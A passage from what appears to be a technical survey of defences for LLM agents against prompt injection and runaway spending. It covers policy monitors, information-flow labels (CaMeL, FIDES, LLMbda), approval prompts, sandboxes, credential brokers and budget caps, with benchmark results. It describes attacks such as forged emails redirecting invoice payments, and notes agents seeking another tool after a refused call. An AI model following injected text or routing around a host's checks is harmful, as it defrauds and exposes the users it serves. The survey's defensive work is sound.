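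An agent's host can easily fail to meet these requirements. A monitor placed between the agent and its MCP servers does not intercept calls to the agent's built-in tools. A list of approved payees gives little protection if the agent can edit the file that contains it. Nobody can verify a language model in the way the third requirement specifies, so a model makes a poor reference monitor even when it performs well.

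In *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a second model judges whether each call suits the agent's role, serves the user's goal and has the right arguments. It receives only the trusted instructions and a short structured history, never the raw text of emails or web pages. The attack success rate fell to 0.65%, and the agent completed only slightly fewer tasks. But nobody can list in advance which calls the second model will allow, whereas a fixed rule always gives the same result for the same call.

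### Rules on tools and arguments

The simplest fixed rules look only at the tool and the values passed to it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor of this kind. Its policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids one tool under certain conditions on its arguments. For the office assistant's invoice task, a policy might look like this:

| Effect | Tool | Condition |
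|---|---|---|
| Allow | `search_mail` | The sender is the paper supplier |
| Allow | `read_file` | The file is in the attachments folder |
| Allow | `pay_invoice` | The amount is at most $5,000 |
| Allow | `send_email` | The recipient is the paper supplier |
| Forbid | `send_email` | The message has an attachment |

The host applies the forbid rules first and then the allow rules, and it refuses any call that no rule covers. If an email persuades the assistant to try to open the payroll, the host refuses the call, whatever reason the email gave, because the payroll is not in the attachments folder.

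When a tool call is refused, the system can end the run, involve the user, or send the agent a message suggesting that it try something else. Shi and colleagues sent such a message in their tests, so an agent could fail at the attacker's task and still finish the user's.

#### Who writes the policy

A company can write permanent rules that apply to every task, and Progent lets it rank sets of these rules so that a lower-ranked set cannot override a higher-ranked one. However, permanent rules are seldom enough, because an action such as sending an email can be what the user wants in one task and a sign of data theft in another.

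Progent therefore has a language model write a further policy for each request. At this stage the model's input contains only the tool list and the user's words, so injected text cannot influence it. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, this initial policy alone cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 2.5%.

The first policy can be too narrow. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The list calls for posting a summary on Slack, but nobody can tell this until the agent has read the email. The agent then needs new permissions, but the text that justifies them comes from a mailbox to which an attacker can also send text.

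Progent handles this in steps. A model first decides whether the latest call is likely to require a new policy, without seeing what the call returned. If so, the model reads the return and proposes one. A solver, which is a program that settles logical formulas exactly, then compares the new policy $P'$ with the old policy $P$. Writing $A(P)$ for the set of calls that $P$ allows, it tests whether

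$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

The host automatically adopts a new policy that permits nothing the old one did not. Any other change needs approval, so an attacker who fools the model cannot add a permission without anyone noticing. Only 6% of the updates on AgentDojo needed approval.

#### What the results measure

With updates switched on, attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time on AgentDojo. On another benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded there involved malicious tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

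These figures are weak evidence about the guarantee, because the researchers automatically approved every expansion to imitate a careless user. The low rates come mainly from how well GPT-4o wrote the policies. When they rejected all expansions, attacks succeeded less often.

A weaker model may write worse rules. Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe repeated part of the AgentDojo test with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both agent and policy writer. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%. With Progent, the agent also made about 15 times as many model calls per task.

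*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool returns could lead the update step to loosen the rules. Tightening the rules can also do harm. The employee's request doesn't include the supplier's account number, so the first policy has to allow `pay_invoice` to any account. After reading a forged email, the policy model might restrict payments to the account in that email. The new policy allows fewer calls than the old one, so the solver accepts it without requiring anyone's approval, and the assistant is then allowed to pay only the thief's account.

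Shi and colleagues state that Progent does not stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs. To stop this attack, the host has to record that the number came from an email.

### Labels that record where data came from

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and checks them before the data is used. An integrity label records who could have influenced a value, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. In the simplest version, data is either trusted or untrusted, and either public or secret. Costa and colleagues also describe a finer version that uses sets of people.

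When a program combines two values, the result takes the more restrictive label of each kind. If $W(x)$ is the set of people who could have written $x$, and $R(x)$ the set of people who may read it, then a value $z$ made from $x$ and $y$ has

$$W(z) = W(x) \cup W(y), \qquad R(z) = R(x) \cap R(y)$$

Suppose the assistant writes a note based on the supplier's invoice and the company's bank balance. The supplier and the accounts department may both read the invoice, but only the accounts department may read the balance. So only the accounts department may read the note, and the note counts as untrusted because the supplier influenced it.

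The same rule applies to a language model's output. The host can't determine which parts of the context shaped a particular sentence, so it gives the output the combined label of everything in the context. A tool's result gets the labels of both the data the tool read and the arguments it received.

Before running a call, the host can then enforce two rules:

- A consequential call may run only if trusted data alone led to the call and to its important arguments.
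- A message may go only to people who are allowed to read everything in it.

The second rule would keep the bank balance out of a payment confirmation to the supplier.

#### Two ways to fill in a payment

The employee asks the assistant to pay this month's invoice from the paper supplier. The company has added a tool, `get_supplier`, that looks up a supplier in the company's records. The company's rule for `pay_invoice` requires the decision to pay and the account number to be trusted, but allows the amount to come from the invoice if it is under a limit.

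| Part of the call | Account taken from the email | Account taken from the supplier record |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to pay | Trusted: the employee asked | Trusted: the employee asked |
| Account number | Untrusted: came from the email | Trusted: came from the company's records |
| Amount, $200 | Untrusted, but under the limit | Untrusted, but under the limit |
| What the host does | Refuses the call | Makes the payment |

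An attacker gains nothing by formatting an email to look like a supplier record. The host assigns the label to the email's body and stores the label separately, so nothing written in the body can change it.

The supplier record is trusted if the assistant looks it up using the name in the employee's request. If the name comes from the email, the record becomes untrusted, because whoever wrote the email chose which supplier to look up. The host must also track what the assistant writes to records. Otherwise, an email could get the assistant to save a new account number in the supplier record and then pay that account as though the company had entered it.

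A recent system called ROPE uses a similar rule. According to *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), ROPE accepts a sensitive argument only if it can trace the value to the user, a source the user has authorised or an authoritative record.

A supplier that really has changed banks has to wait until someone confirms the change and updates the record. An attacker can still inflate the amount up to the limit.

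#### Who assigns the first labels

These checks depend on data being labelled correctly when it enters the system. Narisetty and colleagues consider labelling the least developed part of the designs they reviewed. For instance, text that an employee pastes into a request still counts as trusted. They also note that the deployed form of FIDES, the system Costa and colleagues built, treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted would be safer, though it would probably block more legitimate calls.

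### CaMeL: a program written before reading anything

CaMeL adds labels to the dual-model pattern. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the planner turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python. For the invoice, the program might be:

```python
email = search_mail(sender="paper supplier")
invoice = read_file(email.attachment)
amount = ask_reader("What is the total?", invoice)
record = get_supplier("paper supplier")
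pay_invoice(record.account, amount)
```

An interpreter in the host runs the program line by line, calling the tools itself and passing the invoice to the reader. It also gives each value a tag, called a capability in CaMeL, that records where the value came from and who may read it. The tag on `amount` therefore shows that the value came from the supplier's attachment.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, an ordinary Python function that inspects these tags. The policy for `pay_invoice` could require the account number to come from the user or the supplier record. This check would stop the payment if the planner's program took the number from the invoice. The reader can return a false answer, but it can't change the program or remove a tag.

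CaMeL's interpreter also tracks which data determines whether a call runs. Suppose a program emails an outsider only if the bank balance is above some amount. Receiving the email tells the outsider that the balance is above that amount, even if the message doesn't mention it. CaMeL therefore treats the call as depending on the balance and blocks it.

#### How CaMeL performed

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL, using OpenAI's o3 model, completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. They also report no successful attacks of the kind CaMeL is designed to stop.

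*AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes the two attacks that AgentDojo counted as successful. In one, the user had told the agent to pay as instructed in a document that the attacker controlled. In the other, the agent quoted a hotel review word for word, which was enough to meet the benchmark's test for success.

Garby and colleagues also ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with its policy checks on and off. Some of the runs under attack did not finish, so the totals differ.

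| Model | Policy checks | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| GPT-5.2 | On | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| MiMo-v2.5 | On | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |

Separating the two models stopped nearly all of these attacks. The policy checks stopped the remaining few but reduced the number of completed tasks by almost half, partly because several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, which a rule against untrusted payees forbids.

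The checks are still worth having. The benchmark's attacks mostly try to add an action, which a program written in advance already prevents. In about two-thirds of the pairings of task and attack, the program never contained the calls the attacker needed. Forged facts are a harder test. In Choi and colleagues' experiments, a fixed plan let many of them through, while CaMeL with strict policies stopped them all.

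#### Where the protection can fail

How well the separation works depends on the program the planner writes. One banking task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. In two runs with the checks off, the planner wrote a program with a branch for each tool, and the file's contents determined which branch ran. The attacker could then choose the actions, just as in an ordinary agent.

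Agents that share work create another opening for injection. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out that one CaMeL agent can put a value from a tool into the written instructions it sends to a second agent, whose planner would then read untrusted text as part of its request. The paper's extended interpreter passes such values separately from the instructions, with their labels attached, so the second planner never sees them.

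Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when a branch that depends on a secret changes it, but misses what a program can reveal by not taking a branch. Its designers also acknowledge that some information can leak through side effects such as errors. *SoK* (2026) adds that several transfers that are each permitted may together do something the policies should have prevented.

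TACIT, the system in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), checks the program before it starts. It uses the type system of the Scala programming language to confirm that secret data cannot reach an unauthorised tool. The approach also lets the model define its own functions, which CaMeL's version of Python does not. According to Garby and colleagues, TACIT resisted all but one of 1,926 AgentDojo attacks.

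### FIDES: choosing one call at a time

Writing the whole program first is awkward when the agent has to see one result before deciding what to do next. FIDES keeps the usual agent loop, in which the planner chooses one call at a time, and adds labels to it.

When a tool returns data, the host compares the label of each field with the label of the planner's context. It shows the planner any field that would leave the context's label unchanged, and it stores the others as named variables. The planner might therefore see an email's date but only a variable name in place of its body. It then has three options:

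- It can pass the variable to another tool without seeing the contents. The value keeps its own label, and the host checks that label before the call.
- It can ask an isolated model a question about the variable. The host stores the answer in a new variable with a combined label.
- It can open the variable. The text enters the planner's context, which becomes untrusted from then on.

The third option is the main difference from CaMeL, whose planner never sees tool data. A FIDES planner may read a stranger's email if the task requires it, but afterwards the host blocks any call that needs a trusted context. For example, the office assistant could read the supplier's email to summarise it, but could not then pay an invoice in the same run.

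#### How FIDES performed

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks, none succeeded against either.

The researchers reached those totals by reviewing the benchmark's verdicts by hand. AgentDojo had counted three successful attacks against FIDES with checks and 20 in total against the ordinary agent with checks. The researchers excluded calls that the host had blocked, actions that their policies allowed and attacks that only changed the wording of an answer. The zero therefore means that no attack broke the policies, though injected text may still have had some effect.

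The labels were also close to ideal. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels covered every place an attack could appear. A company labelling its own data would have to guess where attackers might write.

The table gives the share of tasks completed without an attack.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
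|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |
| Average of the four | 84.3% | 41.9% | 50.0% |

The paper's headline claim, that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent, compares two agents with the same checks. With GPT-4o, FIDES's task completion rate was 34 percentage points lower than that of an agent with no checks.

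Some of that loss is deliberate, because the rules are meant to block tasks such as following payment instructions in a file. The rest comes from GPT-4o's difficulty with variables, whose names it often confused. On the travel tasks, FIDES completed 41% with GPT-4o but 68% with o1, a stronger reasoning model. Both models are old, and the loss may be smaller with current ones.

#### What FIDES guarantees

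FIDES satisfies a property called explicit secrecy. Fix one sequence of steps the agent could take, and let $g$ be the effect of those steps on the stored data. If two starting states $d_1$ and $d_2$ differ only in secrets, written $d_1 =_L d_2$, then

$$g(d_1) =_L g(d_2)$$

The public results are the same, so the steps did not copy a secret anywhere public. But the property does not cover the choice of steps. An agent could satisfy the property and still email the supplier only when the bank balance is high, as long as it never put the balance in a message. CaMeL tries to block that kind of leak, but FIDES deliberately doesn't, to keep the agent useful.

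### What the LLMbda calculus proves

FIDES has a proof for one agent loop, and CaMeL has no comparable proof. Garby and colleagues set out to prove a guarantee for any agent written in a small programming language they call LLMbda.

Every value in LLMbda carries a label, as does the conversation with the model, and each step of a program passes the labels on. Code that the model writes runs with the label of the conversation it came from, so a conversation that contains untrusted text cannot produce trusted code. The researchers checked their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics, and they also verified the interpreter that runs the agents.

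The main theorem is a form of noninterference that allows for chance and for runs that never finish. Take two runs whose inputs differ only in untrusted text. Let $\mu(q)$ and $\nu(q)$ be the probabilities that they end with result $q$, looking only at the trusted parts of the result. Each set of probabilities may add up to less than 1, because some runs go on forever or stop at a refused call. The theorem states that a single set of probabilities $\omega$ exists with

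$$\mu(q) \le \omega(q), \quad \nu(q) \le \omega(q) \ \text{ for every } q, \qquad \sum_q \omega(q) \le 1$$

Suppose that with an honest email, the agent pays the supplier in 90% of runs and fails to finish in the other 10%. The theorem rules out a malicious email that makes it pay a stranger in 90% of runs, because $\omega$ would have to be at least 0.9 for each payment, or at least 1.8 in total.

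A malicious email could still make the agent pay the supplier in only 20% of runs and leave the other 80% unfinished. Setting $\omega$ to 0.9 for paying the supplier satisfies every condition. So the attacker cannot redirect the payment but may be able to prevent it.

#### Why the proof does not limit retries or cost

Computer scientists call this kind of guarantee termination-insensitive because it ignores whether a run ends, so an email that keeps the agent checking its work forever doesn't violate it. The guarantee also compares only the final results, so it doesn't limit how many steps the agent takes before a payment.

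LLMbda's interpreter takes a step budget, and the developer has to choose its size. The theorem that connects the interpreter to the mathematics sets no limit, because it covers every result that some budget would reach, however large.

Retries can also weaken the protection of secrets. Whether the host blocks a run can reveal one bit of secret information, and a loop that keeps restarting the run can reveal more each time. Garby and colleagues identify this problem in CaMeL, whose retry loop is outside the interpreter that tracks labels. They also warn that retrying a program that failed partway can repeat actions it has already taken, which for the office assistant might mean paying twice.

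The Randori agent retries only in a practice environment with simulated tools. It revises its program there until the program works, then runs it on the real tools.

#### Making exceptions openly

Some tasks require treating untrusted data as trusted. For example, an employee may ask the assistant to pay the account listed on an invoice. LLMbda has an `endorse` command for this, and a reviewer can find where the program uses it. A second theorem shows that endorsing untrusted data cannot cause secrets to leak, but it does not show that the data is true.

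When not under attack, Randori with GPT-5.2 completed 75% of the banking tasks, about as many as CaMeL with its checks off. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to follow payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The planner had endorsed the file before the agent read it.

Removing the endorse command blocked that attack but reduced the share of tasks completed, from 75% to 62.5% with Qwen3.7-plus and from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5. The tests cover only 16 tasks, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

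### Asking a person as a last resort

Fixed rules leave some calls undecided. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends that the host first refuse anything on a forbidden list, then run anything on a list of low-risk actions, and ask a person about the rest. The paper sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone can undo them. The office assistant could therefore search the mailbox without asking but would need approval to pay an account that is not in the supplier records.

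#### What the person needs to see

Many approval prompts give people little information about the action they are approving. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some products have asked only whether to allow an action, with no context, and most show a raw command on a single line. Even a short command can run code that the prompt doesn't show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a routine-looking request to run a setup script, where a person who approves the request also approves whatever code the script contains.

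For a payment to a new account, a useful prompt would show:

- the payee's name and full account number, next to the account already on file
- the source of the new number, such as an email, with its sender and date
- the amount, and whether the bank can reverse the payment

The host should fill in these details from the call and its labels, because the agent's explanation may repeat a forgery, as it did in Choi and colleagues' attacks on coding agents. The employee also needs a way to check the claim, such as the supplier's phone number from the company's records.

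#### Approval fatigue

People stop reading prompts that appear too often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 incident reports, 80 of which involved agents whose actions were approved automatically. Some users had switched on a mode that allows everything because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. Prompts that gave users too little information were involved in 31 reports, some of which were also among the 80. The reports cover only cases in which something went wrong, so they don't show how often people approve actions carelessly.

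A history of approvals is also weak evidence that an action is safe. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may keep approving out of habit, tiredness or pressure to finish. A host that relaxes its rules after many approvals could therefore be relying on approvals that people gave without paying attention. Permission that lasts for a whole session has a similar weakness, because it also covers calls that injected text causes later.

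The best remedy is to request approval less often. If the office assistant handles 200 invoices a month with four tool calls each, requiring approval for every call means 800 requests. If the host requests approval only when an account is missing from the supplier records, there might be three or four, and the employee could phone the supplier each time.

When Shi and colleagues had a person review Progent's first policy and every expansion of it, the attack success rate fell to 0%. But they assumed that the reviewer had strong security awareness and would never allow payments to unrestricted recipients. A busy employee may be less careful, and an attacker can write an email to persuade both the employee and the agent.

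After a refusal, agents often look for another way to do the same thing. If the employee rejects a payment through `pay_invoice`, the assistant might try a second payment service that the company has connected. The host therefore has to apply the same rule to every tool that can move money.

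## Limits on reach, calls, retries and spending

Rules on individual tool calls work well when each tool does one thing, as `pay_invoice` does, but less well for coding agents, which can write and run programs. The host receives a single call to run a script, but the script might open hundreds of files and contact any server on the internet. Developers therefore also limit what a running program can reach, how long an agent can run and how much it can spend. These limits apply whether or not injected text has redirected the model.

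### Sandboxes and network restrictions

A sandbox is a restricted environment in which the operating system controls which files a program can open or change and which servers it can contact. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, which covers the sandbox in its coding agent Claude Code, contrasts this with permission rules, which are applied before a command runs and depend mainly on the command's text. The operating system restricts the running process and every other process it starts, so the limits still apply when a command does more than its name suggests.

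The table gives the 2026 defaults for three widely used coding agents, based on that page, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and GitHub's documentation for its Copilot cloud agent.

| Agent | On by default? | Files it can change | Network access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex on the user's computer | Yes | The project folder and temporary folders | Off |
| Codex in the cloud | Yes | Those in its own isolated container | Off once the agent starts work |
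| Claude Code | No, the user switches it on | The working folder | No site until the user approves it |
| Copilot cloud agent | Yes | The firewall covers only the network | GitHub's own servers and a recommended list |

During setup, Codex in the cloud has network access and any secrets the user has configured, so it can install what the project needs. Before the model starts work, the host removes the secrets, so injected text in the project's files can't get the agent to reveal them. By default, the host also turns the network off.

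Claude Code's sandbox is less restrictive by default. If the computer lacks software the sandbox needs, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands unsandboxed. Sandboxed commands can't change files outside the working folder, but they can read almost everything else on the computer, including the files that usually hold cloud and server credentials. When a command fails because of the sandbox, the model can retry it outside the sandbox with approval, which brings back the weaknesses of approval prompts. Administrators can close these gaps by making the sandbox compulsory, blocking access to the credential folders and disabling retries outside the sandbox.

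The sandbox also covers only the commands Claude Code runs, not its built-in file tools or any MCP servers. Anthropic does describe ways to isolate the entire program within one boundary.

Sandboxes need to restrict access to both files and the network. An agent with open network access could send out keys it finds on the computer, and an agent with write access to system files could edit them to regain network access. Anthropic also warns that putting a broad domain such as github.com on the list of permitted sites can create a route for stealing data, presumably because anyone can open an account there and receive what the agent posts.

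Users can also remove a restriction without realising how much they have removed. If they turn on network access in local Codex, commands can contact any server unless they also enable a separate feature that enforces a list of destinations. OpenAI's policy for its own use of Codex allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

Blocked requests can be useful evidence of an attack. When the Copilot firewall blocks one, GitHub adds a warning to the proposed code change, showing the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. According to GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026), administrators have been able to set the firewall for a whole organisation since April 2026, but by default it is still set separately for each project.

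A sandbox would help the office assistant less than it helps a coding agent. It could keep `read_file` out of the payroll folder, but `send_email` and `pay_invoice` must reach systems outside the sandbox to work.

### Narrow and short-lived credentials

A credential is a password, key or token that gives software access to a service. Injected text may get an agent to reveal anything the agent can read, so credentials are safest when the agent never holds them.

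OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends keeping credentials for outside services in a broker, a separate program outside the sandbox. The agent's code sends requests without credentials, and the broker adds them if the destination is on an approved list. One key must stay inside the sandbox, where the agent's code can read it. OpenAI restricts that key to connecting the sandbox to OpenAI's service, so a thief could not use it for anything else.

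A broker that adds a password to any request the agent writes is unsafe, because a compromised agent could address the request to an attacker's server. An SC Media article by an employee of the security company Sophos therefore recommends that the broker write the request itself. The agent chooses only the operation and its parameters, not the address. The author found no single product that fully provides this.

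Hiding a credential does not prevent its misuse. An injected office assistant could still request a payment through the broker, which would supply the bank password. The credential should therefore be limited in what it can do. For example, the bank could issue one that works only for payments of up to $5,000 to existing payees and expires after 15 minutes. Expiry limits how long a stolen credential is useful, but an injected assistant could still make a payment within those 15 minutes.

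### What makes a bound effective

Restricting an agent's reach does not make it stop. A sandboxed agent with no network access can keep calling its model all night.

An effective bound is a fixed limit that covers the whole repeated path and that model output cannot lift. This definition follows *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes such a limit from a loop's exit condition. An agent that runs until its model stops calling tools has an exit condition, but text in the context can keep the model calling them.

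Suppose the office assistant researches new paper suppliers, and a second model reviews its report and sends it back for another run if it isn't thorough enough. The host limits each research run to 15 model calls but does not limit the number of reviews. If an injected sentence on a supplier's website makes the reviewer reject the report 20 times, the assistant does 21 runs and can make up to 21 × 15 = 315 calls without any run exceeding its limit.

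If the inner loop allows $a$ calls and the outer loop allows $b$ rounds, the total is at most

$$N \le a \times b$$

Without a limit on $b$, $N$ has no limit. Even when every loop has a limit, the total can be large because the limits of nested loops multiply. For example, three nested loops that each allow five attempts permit 125 calls. A single counter for the whole task is safer because calls from every loop count toward the same limit.

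Counting model calls would not detect background scripts like the ones Ash left running in *Agents of Chaos*. A host could stop such scripts by shutting down the whole sandbox after a fixed time.

### Unbounded loops in published agents

In a July 2026 study, Hou and colleagues searched 6,549 public repositories of Python agent software for missing limits. Their program turns each project's code into a graph of which steps can lead to which. It then looks for cycles that can repeatedly call a model or tool, or keep adding to the context, and checks whether a fixed limit covers each one. The program found 340 possible cases. A language model narrowed these to 74, and two of the researchers confirmed 68 by reading the code.

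The 68 unbounded loops were in 47 projects. Seventeen of them (25%) were retries without a limit, 16 were repeated tool calls and 14 were conversations between agents. The remaining 21 included workflows that returned to an earlier step and evaluators that sent work back.

Three of the confirmed cases show how ordinary the mistakes are:

- A planner in the project LiteRAG asks a model for a plan until its code can read the answer. It discards the errors, so a model that keeps giving badly formatted answers keeps the loop going.
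- A virtual assistant published by NVIDIA adds a request for a real answer whenever the model returns an empty one, then calls the model again. Each attempt lengthens the context.
- In the project Bisheng, a loop calls the model for as long as it requests web searches. The code contains a `break` command, which ends a loop, but it ends only an inner loop that goes through the requested tools.

The 47 projects are 0.7% of those searched. This figure is a minimum, because the program supports only eight agent frameworks and the researchers found seven more unbounded loops when they checked alerts from other methods. They did not run the agents, so they showed that these loops could continue indefinitely but did not measure how often they do.

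In all six false alarms, a limit existed but was in an unexpected place, such as a framework's default of three rounds or a counter outside the loop. A developer reading only the loop would have missed it too.

Hou and colleagues recommend that frameworks set a default budget and apply it to everything a task starts, including other agents. Current products often leave budgets to the developer. In Anthropic's software for building agents, limits on turns and spending are optional, and without them the agent runs until the model finishes. Docker's *Budget* describes limits on money, tokens and time for each run, none of which is set by default. Its run-wide budget counts spending by every agent in the run, so an agent cannot avoid the limit by handing work to another.

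A retry limit also works against the malicious tool that withholds an invoice until the sixth call. A host that allows three attempts stops the calls without relying on the assistant's judgement, but the assistant never gets the invoice.

### Limits on input size and number of calls

In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang and colleagues combine several limits that the host checks before each new model call. They tested three settings.

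| Limit | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens in one call | 8,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| Input tokens in the session | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Consecutive turns with tool calls | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Tool calls in one turn | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Tool calls in the session | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Spending in the session | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

Together with their monitor for sudden growth, these limits stopped all 41 recorded multi-turn attacks under every setting.

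A cap on calls saves more than its size suggests, because the last calls in a run are the most expensive. In the earlier cost example, the starting input was 1,000 tokens, each tool returned 800, and a run of 30 model calls processed 378,000 input tokens. With a cap of 15 model calls, the total is

$$15 \times 1{,}000 + \frac{15 \times 14}{2} \times 800 = 99{,}000$$

Halving the number of calls cuts the input by about three-quarters. At the GPT-5.5 Pro price used earlier, the cost falls from about $23 to about $6, which is still 18 times the cost of the 3-call run in the same example.

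The saving depends on the size of the tool returns. If each one contained 8,000 tokens instead of 800, the same 15 calls would process 855,000 tokens, more than twice as many as the original 30 calls. A limit of 20,000 tokens per call would then reduce the total further. The fourth call would need 25,000 tokens, so the host would refuse it, leaving the total processed at 27,000.

#### When the limits stop legitimate work

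The moderate limits on tool calls stopped every attack, but they also blocked legitimate work. Zhang and colleagues applied them to 60 legitimate workflows of 8 to 12 steps, and all 60 were stopped at the sixth turn because the setting allowed only five consecutive turns with tool calls. This setting is therefore of little use to anyone with long tasks.

The researchers then changed the rule so that consecutive turns counted against an agent only when its input was also growing suspiciously. The new rule interrupted none of the 60 workflows, and the full set of limits still stopped all 41 attacks. However, the $0.10 spending cap stopped seven of the workflows before they finished.

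In a separate live test, the limits blocked 10 of 10 attacks and let all 20 legitimate tasks finish. Those tasks had four steps each, too few to reach the limit that had stopped the longer workflows.

The right limits depend on the agent. The ordinary OpenClaw requests in *Clawdrain* used up to 61,000 input tokens, so the moderate session limit would have stopped the largest even without an attack. The office assistant needs about five model calls to pay an invoice, so a cap of 15 leaves room for a few errors, but researching new suppliers might take 50. Zhang and colleagues advise companies to set their own limits for each application instead of copying the experimental ones.

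Few public tools seem to include such limits. A search of the code of 3,830 MCP servers and related connection software found signs of a relevant limit in 71. None had all four kinds covered by the search: limits on tokens, growth or rate, calls, and cost. These figures may understate how common limits are, since limits on an agent's total spending belong in the host, which the search did not cover.

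### What happens without a spending limit

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed budget overruns from public problem reports on GitHub between 2023 and 2026. They involve ordinary failures such as retry loops, not attacks. One user reported about $2,150 in unintended spending, and another spent $235 in four days on Claude Code.

The catalogue also has 47 supporting entries, such as requests for a missing budget feature. Retry loops are the largest group, with 27 of the 110 entries, spread over 12 frameworks. That count is approximate because two people who sorted the entries by cause agreed only moderately.

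Developers often repaired the faults within a day or two of a report. Khan found no case in which anyone prevented an overrun before a user paid for it. But a prevented overrun would rarely lead to a problem report, so the catalogue can't show how often prevention works or how common overruns are.

A monthly limit on an account does not prevent a single run from overspending. Microsoft points out that such a limit acts on a total known only after that run has finished. It can stop later runs, but it may then also stop everyone else in the company who uses the account.

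### Checking the budget before each call

A call's exact cost is known only after the model has written its answer, so a host that only adds up past costs can exceed its budget by one call. In tests that Zhang and colleagues designed to stay just under the limits, a run with a $0.10 cap cost up to $0.105.

To avoid this, the host can reserve the most that the next call could cost. Let $S$ be the amount spent so far and $B$ the budget. If the next input has $p$ tokens, the answer can have at most $m$ tokens, and the prices per token are $r_{\text{in}}$ and $r_{\text{out}}$, the host makes the call only if

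$$S + p\,r_{\text{in}} + m\,r_{\text{out}} \le B$$

For example, an agent has spent $0.098 of its $0.10 budget. Its next call has 12,000 input tokens and up to 4,000 output tokens, which could cost $0.0042 at Mistral Small 4's prices. The host refuses the call because it could bring the total to $0.1022. If the budget had covered the call, the host would have reserved $0.0042 and returned any unused part afterwards.

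Khan compared this method with existing ones, using a cap of about half a cent. Limits on the number of calls did worst, overshooting the cap by up to 1,395% on an Anthropic model, because they ignored how much each call cost. Methods that tracked spending but checked it after each call let one excessive call through. Khan's program, which reserved money in advance, never exceeded the cap. A four-line counter did equally well in a similar test, so the timing of the check matters more than how sophisticated the software is.

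Khan's default estimate reserved four to six times what calls actually cost, so an agent near its limit may have to stop when it could have afforded another call. The guarantee fails if the provider charges for text that the output limit doesn't cover, which Khan reports for the hidden reasoning of some models.

#### When several agents share a budget

Budget checks can also fail when agents work in parallel. Suppose three agents check a $1 budget at the same moment, when $0.30 remains. Each finds enough money for a $0.25 call and makes it. Together they spend $0.75, which brings the total to $1.45.

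Khan reproduced this fault, and all 30 runs exceeded the cap. When the program let only one agent at a time check and update the balance, none of 30 runs did. Khan's own solution is a budget that the programming language doesn't let code copy. An agent can split the budget and hand over part of it, but code that tries to spend the same part twice won't compile. This guards against programming mistakes, but a correctly written counter gives the same protection at run time.

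### Budgets that grow with verified progress

A fixed budget has to be large enough for the longest legitimate task, so it also gives an attacker a lot to spend. Zhang and colleagues tried releasing money in stages. The agent started with a limit of $0.10. The host raised it to $0.13 once it had verified seven of the task's ten milestones, and to $0.16 after all ten, which left money for the final answer. Neither the model nor a tool could raise the limit by reporting progress.

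They compared this with a fixed $0.10 limit on 24 legitimate tasks, using Mistral Small 4 and switching off their other limits.

| | Fixed budget | Budget released with progress |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 13 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| Stopped by the budget before finishing | 9 | 0 |
| Average cost per session | $0.099 | $0.113 |

The difference is partly due to the order of the tests. Each task ran under both budgets, one after the other, and the second run could probably reuse more cached input at a lower price. When the fixed budget came first, the agent completed 4 of 12 tasks under it and 11 under the staged budget. When the fixed budget came second, the agent completed 9 under it and 11 under the staged budget.

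The experiment also did not test a fixed budget of $0.16, which might have been enough to complete just as many tasks. Releasing money in stages should limit an attack that makes no progress to the first $0.10, but this comparison contained no attacks. An attacker who lets the real task advance while adding pointless work could still reach the higher limits.

The milestones have to depend on evidence the attacker didn't write, for example a match with the supplier record when the assistant pays an invoice. Tasks without such evidence, such as writing a report on the paper market, would need a fixed budget or a person to approve more money.

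### What a cap leaves open

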